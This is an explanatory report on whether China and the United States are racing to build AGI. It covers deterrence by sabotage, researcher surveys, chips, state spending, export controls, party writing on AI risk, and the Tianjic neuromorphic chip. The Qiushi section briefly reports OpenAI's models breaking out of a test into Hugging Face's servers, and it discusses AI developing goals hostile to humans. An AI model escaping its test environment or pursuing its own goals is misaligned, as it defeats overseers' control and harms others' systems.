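Hendrycks and colleagues reply that China can follow the same reasoning. If the American project succeeded, China would be at the mercy of the United States, and if the Americans lost control of their system, China would be in danger along with everyone else. Beijing would have good reason to stop the project either way. It could begin by spying on the developers, then bribe or blackmail insiders to secretly sabotage a model's training, as the Stuxnet computer worm sabotaged Iran's nuclear equipment. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, first by hacking and finally with missiles.

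A national AGI project would be difficult to protect from rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the project's total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Staff could still be bribed, and a rival could threaten a different target. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

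Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that a race would make leaders reckless. Before the first nuclear test, some scientists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead after calculations put the danger below that. Hendrycks and colleagues think officials in an AI race might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control if the alternative was losing to a rival.

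"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a more dramatic project than the one the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed. In the paper, researchers at a compound in the American desert, easy to see by satellite, build superintelligence to dominate the world. The commission asked for contracts with existing companies and priority access to supplies, which would give an attacker a less obvious target. Still, Chinese officials might not find the difference reassuring, since the stated purpose would be to reach AGI first.

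The theory of deterrence is more doubtful. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* points out that progress in AI comes partly from better algorithms and hardware, and says it is hard to see how threats of sabotage would stop those improvements. It adds that if developers learned to protect their projects well against hacking, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues also wrote that large companies were already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence. They expect rivals to act before such a project nears completion, but nobody can tell in advance when that will be.

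A government can also start a race by misjudging its rival. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several scientists from the original Manhattan Project came to believe that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had caused much of their haste. The paper recommends that any government-led AGI project invest heavily in finding out how far China has got, because Western observers have overestimated it before. An American official who translates 通用人工智能 as human-level AI in every Chinese document could set off a race against a country that was mostly trying to put software into factories.

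Opponents of an AGI race can still support large public programmes. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an "Apollo project" for controllable and trustworthy AI in place of a Manhattan Project for AGI. The project would fund security features built into chips and the use of AI in science.

Kapoor and Narayanan's arguments and those of Hendrycks and colleagues both count against the commission's proposal, but they are hard to combine. China has no strong reason to sabotage an American project if a few months' lead matters little, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue. If the lead could bring lasting dominance, they are wrong about the stakes, and the commission is at least right to worry about coming second.

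### Promises that attract money and allies

Harro van Lente, Mads Borup and other sociologists of technology study how promises about the future affect the present. In their account, a promise can attract funding, staff and allies long before anyone knows whether it is true. Once enough people have committed, researchers feel obliged to deliver what they promised, and outsiders join because they fear being left behind. The promise can therefore change what people build even if it is inaccurate.

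AGI fits this pattern well. A scientist tells officials that general intelligence is within reach, and they put the term into a funding call. Other scientists then describe their existing work in the same words to qualify for the money. The number of projects on general intelligence rises, and an official or foreign analyst may take this as a sign that the technology is getting closer. Zilan Qian found that in China, the term "AI+" can likewise help AGI research qualify for funding.

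AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that in the United States, too, the promise of imminent AGI tilts many debates about how AI affects society. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that company leaders have reasons to keep promising AGI, because their firms' market value may partly depend on it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that people use visions of AGI as utopia and as catastrophe to support their calls for power and resources. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) had already warned that the pursuit of machines that outperform people tends to concentrate money and decision-making in an engineering elite.

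But explaining why a promise spreads does not show whether it is true. The promise of an atomic bomb also attracted money and allies, and the bomb worked. Promises of higher productivity from "AI+" presumably win budgets in the same way. The sociologists do give a reason to discount enthusiasm as evidence, particularly when the enthusiasts depend on the funding.

### What AI researchers said in the AAAI survey

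The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research in March 2025. AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, led a panel of 24 experienced researchers, and the society also surveyed its wider community. The survey received 475 responses, about 20% of them from students (AAAI, 2025). Some 67% of respondents gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a company. About 53% of respondents were from North America, 20% from Asia and 19% from Europe.

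*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes the report's best-known result, that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Scaling means improving models by adding data and computing power. Some 77% thought it more important to build AI whose benefits justify its risks than to pursue AGI directly, which 23% preferred.

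The second result is weaker evidence against AGI than it looks, because few people would vote against an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and someone could want both that and AGI. Other answers suggest that most respondents did not want to abandon the goal or reject a role for government. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% opposed halting research until safety mechanisms were in place. According to TechSpot, 82% thought that AGI should be publicly owned if private companies developed it.

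The sample is also limited because respondents chose which of the report's topics to answer questions about. Only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, so the figures on AGI probably come from fewer than 475 people. Those who chose the AGI questions may also have had stronger views on the topic than their colleagues.

In a larger survey, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London analysed 4,260 responses from researchers who had published AI papers. Tech Brew (2025), in an article that seems to describe the same survey, reports that 51% agreed that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. This differs slightly from the AAAI result but is compatible with it, because someone can expect AGI to arrive by a route other than scaling. The London team collected its answers in June and July 2024, so the survey cannot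 show whether opinion has changed since then.

Since both surveys, companies have continued to scale up, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, but they have also changed their methods. OpenAI, for example, trained o3 by trial and error to use tools as it reasoned. A respondent who thought in 2024 that "current approaches" would fall short might regard this training as an extension of those approaches or as the new idea they lacked. The AAAI panel listed long-term planning among the weaknesses of AI systems, and developers have since built models such as GLM 5.2 for long programming tasks. The 76% figure therefore records what one group of researchers thought before much of this progress, and is weak evidence of what they would answer now.

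### Arguments for keeping the goal

A common goal can help people work together even if they define it loosely, but a public programme has to justify its spending to people who may disagree about which projects serve that goal. In *agi (disambiguation)* on jasmi.news, which Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, the writer Jasmine Sun treats AGI as an aspiration for the field and not as a technical milestone. Such an aspiration may be enough for a company whose founder can decide which projects serve it. At DeepSeek, for example, Liang Wenfeng's aim of AGI was reason enough to develop an original model design instead of copying Meta's.

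Defenders also argue that researchers can make an imprecise term measurable. Some have proposed definitions with levels of ability instead of a single threshold. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that such work may reduce the illusion of consensus. They still oppose AGI as the field's main goal, partly because they want researchers to pursue many visions, and many people favour the goal as a way to unite the field behind one.

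Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, are more confident. They use a framework from "A Definition of AGI", which Khoja co-wrote, and conclude that AI was already about halfway to AGI in October 2025. They expect the rest to require mostly ordinary research and engineering. Dan Hendrycks, one of the most prominent opponents of a Manhattan Project for AGI, was the lead author on "A Definition of AGI", so he evidently thinks the term can be made precise.

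An agreed measure of AGI would partly answer Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint that a government could never tell when its project had succeeded. It would not satisfy them, because they think developers learn to score well on tests without making their systems more useful. Even a perfect measure would not show that the government should pursue AGI.

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) argues that a huge engineering project makes sense only after scientists have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and know which questions remain. Nuclear physicists had reached that point by 1942, but according to the paper, AGI research was much further from it in 2020. If Khoja and Hiscott are right that most of the remaining work is ordinary engineering, a Manhattan Project for AGI has since become far more feasible and, by Hendrycks's own reasoning, more likely to provoke an attack.

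## What spending, chips and organisation show about intent

A government that wants to build AGI needs chips, electricity, money and somebody in charge, all of which are harder to disguise than the wording of a plan. Chan named three actions that would suggest Beijing was racing to AGI, and in February 2026 he saw none of them: importing foreign chips as fast as possible, taking control of the country's computing power, and turning against open models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download.

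Spending, chips and organisation would reveal a government that expected AGI within a few years and wanted to be first, but might not reveal one that was working towards it over several decades. They are therefore a better test of whether China is racing than of what its officials mean by 通用人工智能.

### Importing foreign chips or replacing them

Most developers prefer to train large models on chips from the American company Nvidia. A Chinese government trying to build AGI quickly would probably buy as many as the US government allowed. If it mainly wanted AI in factories and offices, it could more easily protect Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, because slower chips are good enough for many everyday uses.

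In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Chan thought a government racing to AGI would have eagerly accepted the offer, but Chinese officials tried to balance imports against the needs of their own chip industry. *China's next five-year bet on AI*, by Arcesati, describes the same caution, with the government encouraging data centres to switch to Chinese chips while allowing some foreign ones for more advanced work.

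Later evidence makes the government's caution about chip imports less revealing, because limiting imports gives up less if China's best laboratories can use better chips abroad. Chinese companies can also rent foreign chips outside China, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Practitioners there described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the best. They said that developers of frontier models still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200, through partners abroad. Moonshot has allegedly used Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia.

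A state that thought AGI was decisive but still ten years away would also have good reason to replace foreign chips, since Washington could cut off sales at any time. After American sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, Xi told scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for". Beijing's handling of the H200 is therefore fairly strong evidence that it is not in a sprint to AGI, but it provides very little evidence about Beijing's long-term aim.

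### Centralising computing power

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips working on one job, with fast connections between them, while running a hospital's chatbot does not. A state that expected large models to lead to AGI would therefore want its chips in a few huge clusters. One that wanted AI used widely could spread them around the country.

In early 2025, most of China's AI chips were spread across clusters smaller than the 100,000-chip ones American companies were building, and many of these smaller clusters were underused. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate cited an estimate that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several clusters of 100,000. In its funding round for general AI, the industry ministry asked for data centres with just 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs, the usual chips for AI) by 2025, about a hundredth of the American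 scale.

The systems on offer have since grown. At the Shanghai conference Huawei showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 of its chips so that they work as one computer. The full version was due in the last quarter of 2026. Huawei announced in September 2025 that it planned to combine 64 of these systems, for a total of more than 500,000 chips. American systems have grown too, and Amazon said in October 2025 that it had nearly 500,000 of its own chips running in a cluster for Anthropic.

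Triolo expects the first SuperPoDs to go to Huawei itself, state-backed cloud providers, telecoms operators, state-owned companies and laboratories that need entirely Chinese equipment. He doesn't expect independent developers to move their main training runs while they have reliable access to Nvidia chips. If he is right, the largest Chinese machines will go first to organisations that mostly do work other than building AGI, which fits the general-purpose reading better.

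Chan also looked for signs that the state was taking over company data centres, and saw none at Alibaba or Tencent. Beijing is building a "Nationwide Integrated Compute Network", but Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, describes it as a long-term project to make better use of scattered resources.

But chips can be scattered for reasons unrelated to AGI. Graylin and colleagues report that superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, business growth and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. These criteria give a provincial governor good reason to want a local data centre, whatever Beijing's view of AGI. The lack of centralisation is therefore only moderate evidence for the general-purpose reading.

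### Open models and the October export controls

Publishing a model that could give China a lasting military advantage would be reckless, because an American laboratory could download it immediately. But a government that mainly wanted Chinese AI to be widely used would have good reason to encourage publication.

Chinese companies have continued to release strong open models. Laboratory leaders at the Shanghai conference said that officials had not pressed them to stop, and that Alibaba had kept some models closed for business reasons. In the same month, however, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models, having already met technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access to the most capable ones.

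Graylin and colleagues offered three explanations for the mismatch: the laboratories had not heard about the policy, officials disagreed about it, or it was narrower than a general move to closed models. The commerce ministry's draft, published on 16 October, supports the third. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process.

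Officials who thought they were about to win a race to AGI would be unlikely to write those exemptions. But the draft does move in the direction Chan said to watch for, because an official could refuse even a simplified licence if a future model seemed too valuable or too dangerous to release. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, even before the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

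Support for open models shows little about whether Chinese developers believe in AGI, since a person can favour open models because they expect superhuman AI. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run models efficiently. Liu expects AI to match or surpass him at this work within a year, and fears a future in which a few companies control the most advanced systems. He concludes that frontier AI should be open and cheap for everyone.

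The government's support for openness is evidence against a race, because it makes little sense if a lead of a few months is decisive. Kristy Loke, a contributor to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, thinks Beijing has implicitly rejected that idea. But a government that saw no value in being first might still want AGI.

### State money and company money

The amounts in this debate are often hard to compare, because some are grants, some are bank loans and some are companies' own spending plans. The dollar figures for China are ChinaTalk's conversions.

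| Money | Source | Amount | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's "AI megaproject", after the 2017 plan | State | About $300 million | Not given |
| Bank of China programme, January 2025 | State-owned bank | 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years | $28 billion |
| Third round of China's "Big Fund" for chips | Mostly state | $47 billion | Not given |
| Further Chinese chip subsidies, reported before March 2026 | State | Up to 500 billion yuan | Not given |
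| Alibaba's plan, February 2025 | Company | 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) over three years | $17.5 billion |
| Amazon, 2024 | Company | $77.8 billion | $77.8 billion |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Company | $75.6 billion | $75.6 billion |
| Google, 2024 | Company | $52.6 billion | $52.6 billion |

The three American companies spent $206 billion in 2024, almost 12 times what Alibaba planned to spend per year, though the figures aren't perfectly comparable because Amazon's includes warehouses. Alibaba has roughly kept to its plan, telling investors in November 2025 that it had spent about 120 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure in the previous four quarters. The American companies have since increased their spending. In February 2026, Amazon alone expected to spend about $200 billion that year, more than 11 times Alibaba's planned annual average.

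State funding appears much larger in China. The Bank of China's programme averages $28 billion a year. In December 2025, the US Department of Energy announced a little over $320 million, about a ninetieth of that amount, for the Genesis Mission, the federal programme that applies AI to science. The real gap must be smaller, because the bank provides loans, insurance and leasing as well as buying shares, and expects most of its money back. Other American agencies also fund AI research.

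ChinaTalk's Skeptic compared the Bank of China's $28 billion with the $100 billion a year planned for Stargate, an American data-centre venture. The comparison shows that American companies can outspend a Chinese state bank. Because Stargate is a company project, its budget does not show that Washington is more committed to AGI than Beijing.

What China spends the money on is better evidence of intent than how much it spends. The megaproject funded dozens of small research projects but no giant computing cluster. The Bank of China's programme covers chips, data and algorithms, but also robots, new materials, biomanufacturing and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and air taxis. However, the bank's chairman named computing centres in eight national hubs as a priority, so some of the money may pay for large clusters. Chip subsidies would help a state build AGI, but they would also help it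 make missiles and cars, or withstand further sanctions.

None of these sums depends on progress towards AGI, though at least some probably would if Beijing were paying for an AGI programme. This supports the general-purpose reading, but not overwhelmingly, because a state that wanted AGI in the long run might well start by funding chips and electricity.

### Who is in charge

Xi and other senior officials clearly take AI seriously. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang in early 2025, and MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, attended a meeting with Li a year later. In July 2026 Xi spoke at the Shanghai conference for the first time in its nine-year history. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), called AI "far and away the technology they care the most about".

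Sheehan also thinks Xi values AI because it can help a huge number of industries. Top leaders would pay attention to AI under either reading, so it is more useful to look at what senior officials are responsible for. The Central Science and Technology Commission, under Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, deals with many technologies, and Liu Liehong is responsible for data and computing networks. No senior official is publicly responsible for delivering AGI. At Xi's meeting with company founders, hardware makers such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD had the most prestigious seats.

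DeepSeek's ownership is harder to reconcile with the general-purpose reading. Liang had told investors not to expect a government rescue, but Graylin reports that DeepSeek was partly state-owned by July. Its valuation depended partly on expected long-term state support. The company has no conventional business model, so a public investor who wanted useful factory software could have made a safer investment.

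The stake in DeepSeek may still be routine. Both central and local governments are trying to buy shares in AI start-ups, and many founders resist because state ownership can hurt them abroad. The buyers may have wanted a share of a famous company, or some influence over it. How they act when research and revenue conflict will be better evidence of their intent than the purchase itself.

### How a chip shortage confuses the evidence

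A state that wants AGI but can't get enough chips may behave much like one that doesn't want it. Both will have small clusters, emphasise efficiency and praise practical applications. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that China would build clusters of 100,000 chips if American export controls allowed it.

A chip shortage makes the absence of a giant cluster weaker evidence that a state is not seeking AGI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state that wanted AGI and had plenty of chips would have a 10% chance of not building such a cluster, while a state that wanted general-purpose AI would have a 90% chance. The absence of a cluster would then favour the general-purpose AI explanation by nine to one. If a shortage of chips raised the 10% to 60%, the ratio would fall to three to two.

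So the severity of the shortage matters. The Skeptic argued that a million new chips in a year is plenty, and that China lacked an investor who believed in AGI enough to bring them together. This was a fair point in early 2025, but it treats all chips as equal. In 2026 China's leading developers still preferred to train abroad, and those who used Huawei's chips had to spend engineers' time adapting their models. Graylin judges that the American controls do hamper Chinese developers, and that nobody at the frontier is getting around them without difficulty. The shortage therefore seems serious for training the best models and milder for most other uses.

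A shortage can also change what people say they want. In *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a theory magazine linked to the party journal *Qiushi*, Yang Jianlei wrote in June 2026 that foreign control of high-end training chips was one of China's main bottlenecks. He also argued that the blockade could help free China from the Western "brute-force aesthetic" (暴力美学) of piling up computing power and electricity, and lead it to a path better suited to its strengths. It's hard to know whether he would still object to the brute-force approach if China had enough high-end chips.

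The offer of H200s eased the chip shortage, yet Beijing still held back. This is the best reply to the Believer, but it was only a partial test of Beijing's intent, because Washington could have withdrawn the offer and Chinese companies had better chips abroad. A clearer test may come soon, as China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, is likely to expand its production of advanced chips in Shanghai, and Triolo expects the government to help decide who gets them.

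### The same test in the United States

By Chan's three signs, the US government is not racing to AGI either. It agreed to sell advanced chips to its main rival, left the largest data centres to private companies, and encouraged open models in its July 2025 action plan. Yet American companies are spending more on the pursuit of AGI than anyone else in the world, so a government can show none of the three signs while companies in its country are already racing.

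The Genesis Mission comes closest to a federal effort to centralise computing, but its deadlines and awards concern scientific problems. Its announced funding is less than Amazon plans to spend on an average day in 2026.

The three signs also miss the main way Washington has acted on its beliefs about AGI, which is through export controls on chips. Chan himself notes that fear of China reaching AGI first became a key reason for these controls. The American government has done more to slow down a competitor than to build AGI itself, and federal spending and data centres alone would not show this.

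Company behaviour is also a poor guide to what the state intends in both countries, but the line between company and state is less clear in China. A Chinese laboratory that is partly state-owned, uses state-allocated chips and needs a state licence to export its models would be hard to call purely private. DeepSeek is already partly state-owned and may soon meet the other two conditions.

### *Qiushi* on an "intelligence explosion"

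*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the party's main theory journal, published a warning about AI on 16 November 2026. It said that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The term usually means AI that improves itself faster and faster. Sheehan said the article's language on existential risk was the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

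jacquesthibs also gives reasons for a more cautious interpretation. Some Chinese readers take 智能爆发, the term in the article, in the looser sense of an "intelligence burst". The warning may be the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the article does not call for AI development to slow down.

*Qiushi*'s other recent writing on AI supports the caution, since the journal evidently publishes several views. On the same day, it published an essay in which Zhou Guoping, a philosopher, described AI as a machine for completing specific tasks, not a new species. He doubted that machine learning could produce another Einstein. In July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website reported growing agreement that loss of control was a real danger, but said China must not refuse to develop AI.

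Other officials and party outlets have raised more ordinary concerns. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote an essay on the dangers of AI. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that his main concern was social stability, followed by cyber threats, and that he did not mention human extinction. On 1 December, two weeks after the *Qiushi* warning, Zhang Hongshi, who heads a provincial academy of social sciences, warned in *People's Daily* of systems going out of control, deepfakes and misuse of data. His remedies included audits, testing and human backup for high-risk systems.

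The *Qiushi* article's warning that AI could acquire goals of its own counts against the view that Beijing sees AI as just another internet. It also weakens the claim that the party's theorists have never seriously considered AGI, since the idea has now appeared in the party's most authoritative journal. But the article is weak evidence of what the state is trying to do, because a government can warn about a technology without planning to build it, as Britain's 2021 strategy showed.

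Chinese companies' intentions are clearer. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic on self-improving AI. By November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". In Thompson's interviews, Martin Chorzempa said Chinese firms were more serious about AGI and self-improvement than most people believed, though he called himself an outlier. If self-improvement works, officials may have to decide quickly whether to support it, restrict it or take it over.

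### What would settle the matter

On the evidence up to early December 2026, Beijing is not racing all-out to build AGI. It is less clear whether it wants AGI eventually, because most of what it has done would be useful whether or not AGI is the goal. The strongest evidence would come from cases where the government had to choose between pursuing AGI and another aim.

| What to watch | Would favour the AGI reading | Would favour the general-purpose reading | Position in early December 2026 |
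|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets new Chinese chips | A few frontier laboratories get most of them, while "AI+" projects wait | Cloud providers, telecoms operators and provinces get most of them | Triolo expects the first large Huawei systems to go mainly to state-linked users |
| Foreign chips | Beijing buys all it can, even at Huawei's expense | Beijing keeps limiting imports after chips become plentiful | Controlled imports, with frontier training abroad |
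| Final export-control list | The best models need a licence that officials regularly refuse | The exemptions for open models survive and officials apply them generously | Draft only, with exemptions |
| State shareholders in DeepSeek | They pay for years of research without revenue | They push the company towards products and industrial customers | Partly state-owned; no public conflict |
| Central budget and leadership | A senior official gets money, a deadline and a human-level target | Money and targets remain tied to adoption | No public AGI budget or official in charge |
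| American federal spending | Congress funds a programme to build AGI | Federal money stays with science and agencies' use of AI | Genesis Mission for science; a Pentagon study of AGI |

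## Whether hardware milestones bring general intelligence nearer

Chips are needed to build AI, but universities and companies often present a new chip as a step towards general intelligence in itself, or announce a machine with as many artificial neurons as a cat or a monkey. If these comparisons with animal brains were sound, a government could measure its progress towards AGI by counting artificial neurons.

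The best-known Chinese example is Tianjic, a chip from Tsinghua University in Beijing that steered a riderless bicycle and appeared on the cover of *Nature* in August 2019. The chip is neuromorphic, meaning its circuits imitate some features of nerve cells.

### Two kinds of neural network

Pei, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture*, describe two groups of researchers, one trying to reach AGI through computer science and the other by copying the brain. The groups use different neural networks, which run best on incompatible hardware, and Pei and colleagues thought this incompatibility was holding AGI back.

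Computer scientists mostly use conventional artificial neural networks, the kind behind large language models. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. For example, inputs of 2 and 3 with weights of 4 and −1 give a total of 5. In the simplest networks, the neuron does not carry this total over to the next inputs.

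In a spiking neural network, neurons send each other identical brief pulses, or spikes, instead of precise numbers. Each neuron keeps a running total, its "membrane potential", which rises when a spike arrives and leaks away over time. If the total passes a threshold, the neuron fires and its total resets. Suppose the threshold is 10 and each incoming spike adds 6. Two spikes in quick succession will make the neuron fire, but if the second comes much later, the first will have leaked away and the neuron won't fire. Lei Deng, one of the chip's designers, says in UC Santa Barbara's *Combined Intelligence* (2019) that this leak helps the brain to filter out noise.

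A conventional network needs a great many multiplications, which graphics chips do very well. A spiking network needs mostly additions, and only when a spike arrives, but the hardware has to store every neuron's potential, threshold and recent spikes. A graphics chip therefore wastes computation on silent neurons. A chip that handles only spikes can't pass on the precise values a conventional network needs.

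### How one core runs both

The Tianjic chip has 156 small processors, or cores, each with five parts named mostly after parts of a nerve cell. The axon receives inputs, the synapse stores weights, the dendrite multiplies and adds, the soma produces the output, and the router sends it to other cores.

Conventional and spiking networks both combine inputs with weights, so they can share the synapse and the dendrite. Only the axon and soma need to change. In conventional mode, the soma looks up its output in a table. In spiking mode, it compares the neuron's potential with the threshold to determine whether the neuron fires. Messages in both modes use the same format, but spike messages are empty because their arrival is the signal, while conventional messages carry a number.

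The designers can set the axon and soma separately, so a core can receive spikes and send out numbers, or the reverse. Pei and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A purely spiking network identified 84.98% correctly. When the team let some cores pass on precise totals instead of spikes, accuracy rose to 96.48% and power use rose from 0.397 to 0.406 watts. Supporting both kinds of network took only about 3% more chip area than supporting one.

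Each core has 256 neurons with up to 256 inputs each, so 156 cores have about 40,000 neurons and 10 million connections, or synapses. The connection count is a little generous, because each core stores only 8,192 weights for its 65,536 connections, so many connections must share weights.

Pei and colleagues also compared Tianjic with the Titan Xp, an Nvidia graphics chip. Tianjic processed between 1.6 and about 100 times as many inputs per second and was between 12 and about 10,000 times as energy-efficient. The smallest gains were on some image-recognition networks, and the largest gain in efficiency was on spiking networks, which are poorly suited to graphics chips.

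These figures somewhat overstate Tianjic's advantage. The larger networks did not fit on the chip, so the team ran them in a simulator, estimated the power from measurements of a single chip, and ignored the overhead of communication between chips. They also fed in one input at a time, whereas graphics chips work most efficiently on large batches. That is a fair test for a bicycle, which has to react to each image as it arrives, but a data centre can usually wait to fill a batch.

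### Five networks on a bicycle

The bicycle could balance, follow a person, avoid obstacles, ride over a speed bump and obey spoken commands. Five networks handled these tasks on a single chip, which used about 0.4 watts.

| Job | Network | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Convolutional network (conventional) | Found people and obstacles in greyscale images of 70 by 70 pixels |
| Tracking | Continuous attractor network (brain-inspired, but using precise values) | Followed a person's position from one image to the next |
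| Speech | Spiking network | Sorted sounds into six commands or noise |
| Balance and steering | Multilayer perceptron (a simple conventional network) | Turned sensor readings into a steering angle |
| Decisions | "Neural state machine" (16 spiking neurons) | Switched between five states, such as tracking a person or avoiding an obstacle |

The state machine coordinated the others. If the vision network detected an obstacle while the bicycle was following a jogger, the state machine switched from tracking to avoidance and sent spikes to a group of hybrid cores, which converted them into a stored sequence of lean angles. The balance network steered the bicycle through that sequence while the state machine waited for the manoeuvre to finish.

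This was a neat piece of engineering, but people had decided in advance what the bicycle could do. The researchers defined its five states and the seven permitted moves between them. They trained the networks before the road test, and taught the balance network to imitate several ordinary control programs that could already keep the bicycle upright. The chip combined existing skills efficiently in one place, but the system did not work out how to ride by itself.

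### The claim and the reaction

Pei and colleagues claimed less than their paper's title suggests. They expected their work to "stimulate AGI development" by leading to more general hardware, and did not claim that the bicycle was generally intelligent. They also suggested using the bicycle for AGI research, by adding bad weather, new languages or more people and studying how the system adapted. That would have been a much better test of generality, but they reported no results from such experiments.

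Several journalists doubted even the modest claim. MIT Technology Review called the suggested route to more general AI "a bit bold", and Udemans, writing for TechNode, thought the AGI claim was "probably overblown". Both were more impressed by what the chip showed about Chinese chip design. PBS's *The little bicycle that could, thanks to artificial intelligence* (2019) noted that the bicycle could not learn from experience as it rode.

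The Tianjic researchers admitted in an email to *The New York Times* that existing hardware could reproduce the bicycle's skills, according to *And Now, a Bicycle Built for None*, the newspaper's article as reprinted by Pulse Uganda. The demonstration was therefore evidence that Tianjic was efficient and flexible, but not that it made a new kind of behaviour possible.

State media were more enthusiastic. In the *China Daily* article *New chip is brain for bikes as AGI creeps ever closer*, Zhang (2019) defined AGI as the ability to learn any intellectual task a person can. The article cited MIT Technology Review on China's progress in chipmaking but left out the magazine's doubts about AGI.

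Tsinghua University's *“Tianjic Chip” selected as China’s Top 10 Scientific Advances of 2019* describes a competition run by a centre under the science ministry. Five journals nominated 320 projects, invited experts narrowed them to 30, and the ministry asked more than 2,600 specialists to vote for the final ten. The accompanying description of Tianjic repeats the paper's abstract almost word for word, including the sentence about stimulating AGI. China's State Council, in its own report of the list, described Tianjic only as "a hybrid artificial intelligence chip".

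The ministry was evidently comfortable with AGI as a scientific aim in early 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT, but copying the abstract doesn't necessarily mean it had adopted that aim as policy. The voters chose among published discoveries, including ones about lunar rocks and the structure of a pig virus, and didn't test whether Tianjic brought AGI closer.

Shi Luping, the head of the team, described the chip in terms that fit either reading of Chinese policy. In 2019 he called AGI a long-standing dream of mankind. But in *Chinese researchers develop hybrid chip design that holds promise for ‘thinking machines’*, he told Zhang and Dai about a "chip for general AI" and recommended it for many industries, such as self-driving cars, robotics and automation.

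### What became of Tianjic

In 2019 Deng said the team planned to wire hundreds of chips together into a brain-like computer. He explained that the first chip "optimized function, not performance" and that the next would be faster.

The faster chip, TianjicX, appeared in 2022. Tsinghua University's *Published in Science Robotics* (2026) describes its use in Tianjicat, a robot that played the cat in a game of cat and mouse. The robot recognised sounds and objects, avoided obstacles and made decisions at the same time. Compared with an Nvidia board for small robots, TianjicX cut the delay in running several networks by almost 99% and the power they used by about half. These are large improvements for a battery-powered robot, but Tianjicat's skills are much like the bicycle's.

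The team then turned to vision, and in January 2025 its Tianmou chip, a brain-inspired image sensor, made a list of China's top ten scientific advances of 2024, according to Tsinghua University's *2024 Top 10 Scientific and Technological Progresses of China Released* (2026). Shi also won a national award for his work on neuromorphic chips. Tsinghua University's *2025 National Innovation Pioneer Award Announced* (2026) says the award recognised a foundation for China's control over its own AI chips and for "low-power general intelligent technologies". By then the university was emphasising self-reliance and energy saving at least as much as general intelligence.

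### Machines as big as an animal's brain

Tianjic is tiny for neuromorphic hardware. Other teams have tried to match the number of neurons in an animal's brain, beginning with simulations on ordinary supercomputers.

In November 2009, Dharmendra Modha's team at IBM announced a simulation larger than a cat's cortex, with 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses. It ran on a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that the work was part of SyNAPSE, a programme of the American military research agency DARPA, and won the Gordon Bell Prize for high-performance computing.

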